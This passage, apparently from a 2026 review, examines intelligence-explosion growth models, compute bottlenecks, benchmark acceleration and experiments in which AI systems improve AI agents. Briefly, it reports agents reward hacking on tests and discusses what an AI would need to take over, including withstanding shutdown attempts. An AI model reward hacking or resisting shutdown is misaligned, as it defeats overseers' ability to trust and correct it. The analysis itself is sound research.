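The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain in efficiency went straight back into research. In practice, a company has to build and test an improved system before using it. Ord therefore works out what happens when improvement comes in separate rounds.

Suppose each round adds A² to A. In the continuous version, with r = 2, an AI that starts at 1 reaches infinity after one unit of time. In rounds, A goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is very fast, but if each round takes six months, A is still finite after ten years because it has made only twenty finite gains.

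So infinite growth in finite time requires infinitely many rounds in finite time, and the generation time has to shrink towards zero. Ord proves that A reaches infinity in finite time if and only if two conditions both hold:

- The times of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

Both conditions are needed. If the first fails, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, and if the second fails, A never gets past some finite level. The gain per round doesn't have to grow, since adding 1 to A each round is enough if the rounds get short quickly enough.

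Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who described it in 1985. Suppose that AI researchers do all the work of making computers faster, and that they themselves run on those computers. The first doubling of computer speed takes 2 years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes 1 year, the third takes half a year, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years

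After four years there have been infinitely many doublings. The arithmetic is the same as in Christiano's sequence of 6, 3 and 1.5 months.

Rounds of improvement can keep getting shorter without producing a singularity. If they take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is finite and there is one. But that singularity would take about 100 years to arrive, while the first sequence would include more than 12,000 rounds in its first ten years. Whether a model contains a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how much time people would have. Ord warns that a steady tenfold speed-up, with no singularity, would bring a decade of progress every year.

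He thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come close to zero. An AI agent can already rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes it good at research, and the gains would soon run out if nothing else changed. Improving the main training process takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology takes decades. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more, although developers can also improve an existing model without starting again.

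In the continuous model, where the growth rate is proportional to a power of A, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity (a vertical asymptote). If improvement instead happens in discrete rounds, growth can be faster than exponential whenever the gains increase quickly enough, but a singularity also requires the length of the rounds to shrink toward zero. Ord concludes that very fast growth without a singularity is the default.

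With a minimum generation time, growth in an explosion would first speed up, then settle into a very fast exponential, and finally level off when it reached some other limit. Suppose that in Solomonoff's example no doubling can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 46.5 months, and each later one takes a month. After four years, when the original example reaches its singularity, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start and still doubling in speed every month. A year later they are about 260,000 times as fast as at the start.

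A short run of data can't show which kind of growth is under way. If some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, its growth would be faster than exponential, but the measure would never reach infinity even if the pattern continued.

The choice of measure matters too. If an AI's average time between mistakes rises to infinity, that may only mean it now gets every task of a certain kind right, and it could still be bad at other kinds.

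Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar limit in a different way. The reproduction number in his model, R, compares how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how quickly research gets harder. Like the multiplication factor in Yudkowsky's nuclear comparison, R has to be above 1 for gains to build on one another.

More money or staff can speed up progress in this model without changing R. But they can't make the amplification arbitrarily fast, because each improvement has to go through a development cycle before it helps with the next one. The maximum rate is ln R divided by the length of the cycle. If R = 2 and the cycle takes six months, a small extra gain can double at most once every six months. R can also fall back below 1 as the easy ideas run out, so an explosion may be temporary.

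### Do AI researchers need more chips?

The basic model assumes that more research labour alone is enough to speed up research. But AI research also needs experiments, and experiments need chips. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no additional chips, the researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

How serious this would be depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, researchers can largely make up for missing experiments by thinking harder, for example by choosing experiments better or running them on smaller models. If σ is below 1, the missing experiments limit progress however hard researchers think.

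For example, suppose that researchers and compute are equally important and a company has one unit of each. With σ = 0.5, research effort is

1 / (0.5/compute + 0.5/researchers)

With one unit of each, effort is 1. With 100 times as many researchers, it is 1.98, and adding more can never raise it above 2. With σ = 2, 100 times as many researchers raise effort to about 30, and there is no upper limit. A software-driven explosion, one that uses a fixed stock of chips, is therefore plausible in the second case, but in the first it is plausible only if ideas get easier to find as AI improves.

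Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that would suggest compute can substitute for labour.

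Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, at 2.58, which means that the two replace each other easily. But the largest models grew enormously over the years studied, and testing what works on them may require experiments of nearly the same size, so a useful experiment came to need more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that counted experiments at close to full size instead of raw compute. On that measure, experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

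So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers can learn from small experiments. Chan and colleagues see evidence on both sides. Some small experiments predict what happens in larger models, and AI researchers might find better ways to predict this. But other small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale.

The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, their estimates would still hold. If it changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong because it assumes in effect that the number of full-size experiments never changed. The headcounts also include staff who don't do research. With so few observations,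 neither estimate is a good reason to rule a software-driven explosion in or out.

Even with unlimited chips, a million AI researchers might not all have useful work to do at once. In the basic model, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, whether there are ten or ten billion. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of changes and tests, each building on the last. AI research also has steps that must be done in order, and large groups must avoid duplicating work.

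Trammell proposes that there is a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once, and that better technology raises it. What happens after AI takes over research depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the basic model is right. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it only keeps up with ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up growth without making it accelerate indefinitely.

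AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with everything the others know. That could raise the ceiling a lot at once but would not remove it. Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

### The economic models of 2026

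Most of the models so far assume that AI can do all AI research. Two economic models published in 2026 start from the present, when people still do part of that research.

The one that METR presented in July is by two of its researchers and seven other economists. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, look for the point at which AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply three numbers:

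- the return on research, as defined above
- how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. They use 1 for the return on research, because estimates suggest that algorithms' efficiency and the resources going into research have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the third number, with capability measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For the product to reach 1, the second number has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

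They compare this with what has happened since early 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time there was little clear evidence that AI made engineers faster, but Anthropic staff later estimated that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold, which would have required about a ninefold gain.

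On these figures, AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably too high, which would put the true figure further below the threshold. But they also think the gain per point has been rising, so the average since 2025 may understate the gain from the newest models.

The threshold itself is uncertain. METR (2026) cites another estimate, that algorithms now become ten times as efficient each year when every part of AI development is included. Using that figure instead of the tripling, with everything else unchanged, would lower the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9%. METR calls the calculation "very loose" and a first draft, and says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

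Tadepalli objects to treating research ability as a single quantity, which in the basic model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, while improving only capability spreads the same AI workforce over more tasks.

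To measure capability, he uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes half the time. He then estimates how much research work consists of longer tasks, and uses this to estimate how much of the work AI takes over as its time horizon grows. Each of his two conditions becomes a return that has to exceed 1, much like the return on research. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency only just exceeds the threshold.

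Because the inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for them. Both conditions held in 49% of the runs. That figure depends on the ranges he chose and on a model that leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, so it doesn't mean an explosion is 49% likely. The simulations are more useful for showing how strongly the result depends on the rate of efficiency progress. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten, and a similar uncertainty could reverse the result of Cunningham and colleagues. AI companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing better data.

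*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a third model, which adds the loop in which better AI raises economic output, which then pays for more research. The model also lets progress in one field help research in others. In a simple simulation with software research fully automated and other sectors 5% automated, a singularity occurred within six years. Ord's result is a reason not to take that timeline literally, but the simulation suggests that several weak loops can add up to a strong one. Research tasks that are hard to automate did not prevent this in the model, as long as automation advanced fast enough.

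Together, the models make a software-driven explosion plausible, but they don't show that one has begun. Their estimates fall close enough to the threshold that small changes in the data can move them across it. Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold, which makes it especially important to measure how much AI speeds up research inside the companies.

### Speed without rivals

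Most of these equations describe the speed of progress in AI as a whole, or at a single developer in isolation. They don't model whether the gain stays with one project.

A calculation that applies the same equation to each company separately can't be evidence that gains stay local, because it assumes that they do. This is easy to miss, because the calculation can seem to show one company pulling away. With r = 1.2 and a rival three months behind, the leader's AI is about 1.35 times as efficient as the rival's when the leader has been going for a year, about three times after four years, and nearly eight times after four and a half. The gap grows like this only because nothing passes between the two companies in the calculation. The rival never hires the leader's staff, reads its papers or copies its product.

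Burtsev's model does include several developers, and it allows improvements to pass between them. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own work, so that neither could keep an explosion going alone. If each also gains 0.6 from the other's improvements, the number for the pair is 1.2, which is enough to keep one going. In one of his scenarios, three developers who shared a lot took 2.8 years to go from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, while developers who kept most of their improvements to themselves took 6.1 years. He chose the inputs for illustration, so the years are not forecasts. Still, if an explosion depends on sharing, no single project is likely to keep the gains to itself.

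None of the models covers the step from a lead to control of the world, or what an AI with such a lead would want. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a small gap in technical skill between companies or countries could become a large gap in power, but they argue this separately from their equations. They also point out that AI could become much better at improving algorithms, where it can quickly check its own work, without improving as fast at tasks where success is harder to measure. Such an AI could speed up AI research enormously and still lack many of the abilities it would need to overcome human opposition.

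## Whether progress has come in jumps: past technologies and AI benchmarks

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about sudden progress mostly from individual cases, such as the Wright brothers' aeroplane and AlphaGo. Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts had already tried to count such cases. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020), they looked for jumps in the history of ships, explosives, bridges and other technologies to learn how surprising a jump in AI would be.

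### Thirty-eight technological trends

The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies whose progress might have jumped by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs showing abrupt changes. Then they looked for measures with usable data, which left 38 trends in about 21 areas. The set is heavily skewed towards jumps, as AI Impacts acknowledges in *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, because the researchers were looking for them.

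The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention now takes it to 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to count as a real departure from it.

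They found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress. Only 14, spread over 12 of the trends, were both large and robust. Ten events caused these 14.

Nuclear weapons caused one of the largest jumps. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), chemical explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful over about a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. They used a newly discovered source of energy and a chain reaction that needs a critical mass, which fits Yudkowsky's picture of a threshold. They also followed a sharp rise in spending, which is how Christiano explained the leap in Go.

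The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was a different sort of jump. The aeroplane crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest ocean liners, but aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years. They did not affect the transatlantic speed record until one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles. Grace calculates that if the Wrights' 1903 aeroplane could have flown that far, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Intercontinental missiles later produced a similar jump, and she thinks someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted it.

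The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is measured against. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been following a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, like the growth equation with r above 1. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Ships could not keep growing along that curve, and by many measures nobody built a bigger one than the *Great Eastern* for forty years.

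The study gives two base rates for large, robust jumps. Each trend had about 0.001 of them a year, or roughly a 1% chance of one per decade, but they made up about 14% of the progress in an average trend. The second figure is more useful for AI because AI can progress a lot in a year. If the step from human-level AI to something far stronger were a typical stretch of progress in one of these trends, it would have about a one-in-seven chance of coming in a large jump. The 14% figure is probably too high for technology in general because of how the researchers chose the trends.

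Neither figure shows whether AI is more like explosives or like telecommunications capacity, which rose between 1840 and 2015 without a jump worth ten years of progress. The study included only two AI trends. Chess programs had no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018, and neither did image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won a major contest in 2012. But a jump worth five years of today's AI progress could be enormously important, and the study would not have counted it.

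Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with faster growth. Fifteen of the trends had at least one sharp change of pace, and in fourteen of those a change coincided with a jump. She warns that this was a quick observation and needs checking.

### A steeper line since 2024

Sceptics have cited the smoothness of AI progress as evidence against an intelligence explosion. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) pointed to the steady relationship between compute and performance and wrote that no inflection point had appeared.

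*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Two separate straight lines fitted those three measures best, one for ordinary language models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning puzzles, showed no change of pace. The three that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train models on them.

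This acceleration is real, but it isn't evidence that AI caused it, since people developed the new training methods. El Louadi was wrong that progress had never changed pace, but he may have been right that people were still driving it.

Epoch AI calculates that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and has risen by 14 a year since September 2024. The new trend line starts about 4.7 points above the old one, or roughly nine months of progress at the earlier rate. By the standards of the AI Impacts study, this jump was small, but growth was much faster afterward.

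| Model | Released | Score | Trend line on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 163.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 |

The last score comes from Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026. It is six points above the line, or about five months early, and at the top of the range in which Epoch expected 90% of new records to fall. It may be the start of a still faster trend. It also followed a flat summer, since no model released by mid-August had beaten Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched the new score by 17 November, so on this measure Anthropic's lead over OpenAI lasted days.

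A high benchmark score also doesn't show that a model can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, has sped up too. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the measure's developers, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year. For models released since 2024, the blog post *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time at about three and a half months, or about tenfold growth a year.

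Its author expected the pace to slow back down in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly expanding their use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, but it had started as a small share of their compute. Once it takes up a large share, they can't keep expanding it at the same rate.

The results for 2026 are hard to interpret. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of 14 hours, nearly three times that of the model it replaced. But the horizon was only one hour if the AI had to succeed 80% of the time, and on that stricter measure the model was on trend or slightly below it. Todd estimated that the next model, Claude Mythos, would have a horizon of about 40 hours. The longest task in METR's test took people 30 hours, so the test could not measure a horizon that long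 or distinguish a jump at that level from ordinary growth. Others distrust the measure altogether. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that it isn't designed well enough to justify how much people rely on it.

### Bugs, theorems and algorithms

Benchmarks measure what AI can do in a test. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), by two METR researchers, instead compares public records from three fields to see whether the pace of discovery has changed. AI agents collected the data, and METR expects that some mistakes remain.

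Security flaws gave the clearest result. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in the whole of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39. Microsoft was disclosing flaws at about two and a half times its 2025 rate, but only 1.3% of its 2026 disclosures show any sign of AI involvement. Some of the increase may come from companies spending more on ordinary bug-hunting because they are worried about AI.

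METR found that progress in mathematics has probably accelerated, but that the acceleration is hard to measure. New combinatorics papers on the preprint server arXiv roughly doubled from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but more papers need not mean more discoveries. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, examined a sample of arXiv papers from several fields and found no increase in the number of figures, tables or theorems per paper.

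METR also checked five older lists of famous open problems and found that AI had helped to solve two of the problems and half of a third in 2026. METR called this weak evidence at the time, but it is stronger now. In November, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which was on three of those lists. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also reports that its new model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing.

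Progress in algorithms showed no clear acceleration in any of seven series. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013. The most relevant series for recursive self-improvement is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on fixed hardware. AI has contributed five improvements, but they make up a fairly small share of the total. Progress on the speedrun became more regular from September 2025, and METR can't rule out that contestants were using AI without saying so.

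METR found the result for algorithms puzzling, because other researchers had reported in January that a simple AI system beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried. One explanation is that AI companies have a strong reason to keep faster training methods secret, whereas software makers normally publish the flaws they fix. Anthropic also limits how much its public models will help with developing frontier AI, so outsiders may be working with weaker tools than the company's own staff. The public record therefore gives little support to the claim that AI is speeding up AI research, but a speed-up inside AI companies could easily be missing from that record.

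### How a smooth index can hide a jump

An index can rise steadily while one of the skills it includes goes from useless to excellent, partly because of averaging. Todd counts 37 benchmarks in Epoch's index. If the score on one rose by 80 percentage points, a simple average would go up by only about two. Epoch's method is more complicated than a simple average, but a single benchmark still has limited influence on the total.

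The other part is that steady growth in ability can itself produce a sudden change in results. To build a mathematics index for its April report, Epoch AI assumed that the chance of an AI answering a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the AI's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger systems from weaker ones. If a = 3 and b = 0, and ability rises in steps of 1 from −2 to 2, the chance of success goes from 0.2% to 5%, 50%, 95% and 99.8%. The AI goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding in two steps, even though its ability rises steadily.

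Something similar happened in 2026 on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Claude Opus 4.5 solved fewer than 10% of them and Claude Fable 5 solved 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. On Epoch's overall index, Fable 5 was half a point above the trend line.

Hacking is a more worrying case. Claude Mythos was dramatically better at hacking than earlier models, yet outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch's index. Anthropic's internal index put it well ahead of trend. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "a significant jump in cyber capabilities" and says it meets the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's safety framework. The model's overall score of 169 was still within the range predicted from Epoch's trend.

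In Yudkowsky's 2008 story, the AI's decisive step was to break into other people's computers. Someone who watched only a general index could miss the point at which an AI became able to do this, just as someone who watched only the transatlantic record before 1919 would have had no warning of the aeroplane. Tracking dangerous skills separately would address this, as Grace suggests one could have done with rockets. Even with one exceptional skill, an AI would be well short of a decisive strategic advantage if it could not also plan for months, keep its hardware running and withstand people's attempts to shut it down.

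### Fast growth without a jump

Smooth growth can be forecast, but that helps only if people can act on the forecast in time. Suppose a government takes two years to write a law and bring it into force. If time horizons double every seven months, they grow about elevenfold in that time. If they double every three and a half months, they grow about 116-fold. At the faster rate, a law drafted for AI that can handle one-hour tasks would take effect when AI could handle tasks that take a person nearly three working weeks, even if growth had followed the forecast exactly.

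Software security is an early test of whether people can keep up. The security company VulnCheck, whose figures METR cites, counted 45% more newly disclosed vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months. The number that attackers were known to have exploited rose by only 10%. Defenders appear to have coped so far, though attackers often start exploiting a vulnerability months or years after its disclosure.

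## Experiments in which AI systems improve AI systems

Benchmarks and public records show how fast AI is progressing, but not how much of that progress comes from AI itself. In 2025 and 2026, several research teams studied AI's contribution directly on a small scale. They let an AI system change an AI system, kept the changes that raised its score, and repeated this for days or weeks.

Most of these experiments change only the harness, which is the software that gives a language model its instructions, tools, memory and rules for deciding what to try next. They do not retrain the model itself.

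*What Improves, Who Drives It* classifies such experiments by what changes and where the feedback comes from. A system can improve a single piece of work, its model, its harness, the tasks it practises on, or its improver, which is the procedure that proposes, tests and keeps changes. The feedback can come from people, test results, another AI's judgement, or a grading method that itself changes. The review's central point is that a better agent isn't necessarily a better improver. To test whether an improver has got better, researchers have to give the old and new versions the same starting system and budget, and compare how much each improves that system.

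Autoresearch, a well-known 2026 loop by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, illustrates the difference. An agent edits the code that trains a language model and keeps each edit that improves a test score. It ran 700 overnight experiments, according to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The loop can improve the training code, but it doesn't change the agent that makes the edits, however long it runs, so the review classes autoresearch as improving only a piece of work.

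### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine is a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that changes its own code only when it can prove that the change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system started with a simple coding agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, an agent studied the records of its own test runs, chose a feature to add, and wrote it into its own code. The system then tested the new version on programming tasks and kept it if it could still edit code. Later rounds could build on any version kept, but the system was more likely to pick those with high scores and few descendants.

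The agents gave themselves more precise editing tools and started to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. The share of tasks they solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, another set of programming tasks.

They also seem to have become better at improving agents. When the researchers had the original agent make all the changes, scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. However, changing an agent's code is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at changing itself.

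Much of the gain carried over to other models. The harness developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the SWE-bench score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19% to 59.5%, and that of OpenAI's o3-mini from 23% to 33%. Transfer between tasks was uneven. The agent developed on SWE-bench doubled the original score on Polyglot, but the one developed on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%.

People supplied the model, the tests, the compute and the rule for choosing which version to build on, and the agents could not change any of these. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues do not settle whether a longer run would have brought further gains.

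### An improver that can change itself

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people had written the procedure that each agent used to look for improvements. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) let the system edit this procedure too, by putting the improver and the agent that does the tasks into one program. It also included tasks other than programming. Getting better at programming helps an agent to modify itself, but an agent that got better at writing poetry, for example, would not automatically get better at rewriting its code. The system practised for 100 rounds on predicting which papers AI conferences had accepted and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot. During these rounds it wrote itself a performance log and a memory of which changes had worked and which had backfired.

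The researchers then gave the improvers a new job: producing an agent that could grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds with the original improver, the best agents had a median score of 0%. With improvers from the earlier runs, the median was 63%. It was 62% when the researchers transferred only the improver, without the agent it had been working on. This is probably the clearest evidence so far that an AI system has become better at improving agents, and not just at its task.

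But the jump from 0% to 63% exaggerates the effect. The original agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and part of the gain came from fixing that. Earlier experience also helped mainly at the start. After the researchers let systems go on changing their improvers for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 64% and those without it reached 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers began with a good human-designed grading program, its accuracy on the full test rose only from 56.1% to 60.1%.

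### The ignition test

Programming and grading are only stand-ins for AI research. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, used actual AI research tasks, such as training a model to meet a target and improving another agent's harness. In AIDE², their system at the company Weco AI, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 rewrites a research agent that runs on Google's cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Each version of the research agent gets the same budget, so a higher score has to come from better methods, not more compute. The system keeps a rewrite only if it scores better on data the research agent never sees.

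In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites of a research agent and kept seven. The agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Two other full runs kept only two and four rewrites. The final agent from the main run also matched or beat Weco's agent on four benchmarks that weren't used to select rewrites, including one in weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the tasks used to develop it. The agent also did less reward hacking, which means raising its score without achieving what the test is meant to measure. Its rate of reward hacking on a separate set of tasks fell from 55% to 32%.

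The seven successful rewrites came at rounds 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so they did not arrive faster as the research agent improved. There was no reason to expect them to, because Weco's own agent proposed all the rewrites and never changed. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test, in which an improved research agent took over proposing rewrites. They reason that self-improvement can accelerate only if the new agent does this better than the agent that produced it. Over three runs of 50 rounds each, the average final score was 0.780 with the improved agent proposing rewrites and 0.782 with Weco's.

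The improved agent got close to its final score in about 20 rounds instead of 40, but results varied too much between runs for this to be conclusive. Both agents' average final scores were also close to the main run's final score. That may be about the best Gemini 3 Flash can do on these tasks within the budget, in which case the final scores could not show which agent was the better improver. Srikanth and colleagues say that a more conclusive test would have cost too much.

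Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) got a clearer result in *MetaRSI / RSI2* with a system that could change its training data and its model as well as its harness. One model did all the work without help from a stronger AI, and the system could revise its own improver after each round. *What Improves* reports that in the second round the revised improver added 7.2 points to the test score, while the original added 4.9. After five rounds, the total gains were 26.2 and 20.7 points, respectively.

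So the improver had got better, but the gain per round still shrank, whichever version was used. Some of the decline may come from the tests, because a system that already solves most of the tasks has few points left to gain. The comparison also leaves out the resources spent on revising the improver, which could have been used to run extra rounds with the old one.

### Why the gains level off

Returns probably diminish partly because the model is frozen. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that returns must diminish if quality has an upper limit and the set of changes an agent can reach stays the same. To avoid this, the set has to keep growing, which it can do even if the model stays the same. For example, an agent may be unable to tell whether a code repair works because the tests sometimes fail at random. If it writes a script that handles the random failures, later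 versions can check repairs that earlier ones could not.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, build on an idea of the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that machines below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build more complex ones. They suggest that the dividing line for AI is introspection, which they define as a system having a sufficiently complete description of itself and being able to use it to simulate its own workings. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result about what programs can compute, implies that such a program is possible. They find no evidence that today's language models have this ability, and suggest that its absence may be why most self-improvement loops soon stall.

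The theorem shows that such programs can exist, but not that self-improvement needs one. The threshold is a hypothesis based on an analogy, and no measure of complexity shows how far a model is from it. People keep building better models without a complete description of how the current ones work, and AI agents that took over this work could presumably do the same. The argument therefore applies better to a program that rewrites itself, as in Yudkowsky's 2008 story, than to agents that train a successor.

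Some evidence suggests that the threshold is simply the capability of the underlying model. *Dalek* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment called STOP, in which a program for improving other programs received its own code as input. Average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. A loop that stalls or fails with one model may therefore work with a better one. The Darwin Gödel Machine used a model from 2024, so it may do better with a newer one.

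Self-improving systems also depend on outside tests. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite research showing that language models often make their answers worse when they revise without outside feedback. Tan and colleagues surveyed 45 self-improving systems and found that 69% relied on an automatic check, such as running code or comparing an answer with a key. They found only one working self-improvement loop for tasks where success depends on expert judgement, and it covered a narrow task in law.

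A system that tries to improve its own tests might get better only at passing them. According to *What Improves*, a system called the Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its graders as its agents improve, but still relies on known correct answers to decide when to replace a grader.

### Benchmarks of automated AI research

Most benchmarks in this field measure whether an agent can do AI research, not whether it becomes a better researcher by doing it. RE-Bench compares agents on research engineering under different time limits, and PostTrainBench measures how much an agent can improve a model through further training with limited resources. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) tests how well agents choose data for such training in several subjects.

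*What Improves* points out that the meaning of a high score depends on how the benchmark checks results. In AI4AI-Bench, an agent proposes a better method, and the benchmark independently retrains a model to test it. RSIBench-Data selects the best version using some of the same tasks that determine that version's official score, so a high score is weak evidence that the gain would carry over to new tasks.

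Other studies suggest that gains often carry over only partly. *ParetoRSI-Gym* cites work in which harnesses tuned on one set of tasks kept only some of their gains on new tasks. *Dalek* cites a comparison in which automatically improving the harness did not consistently beat the simpler approach of using the same resources to let an unchanged agent do more computing on each task.

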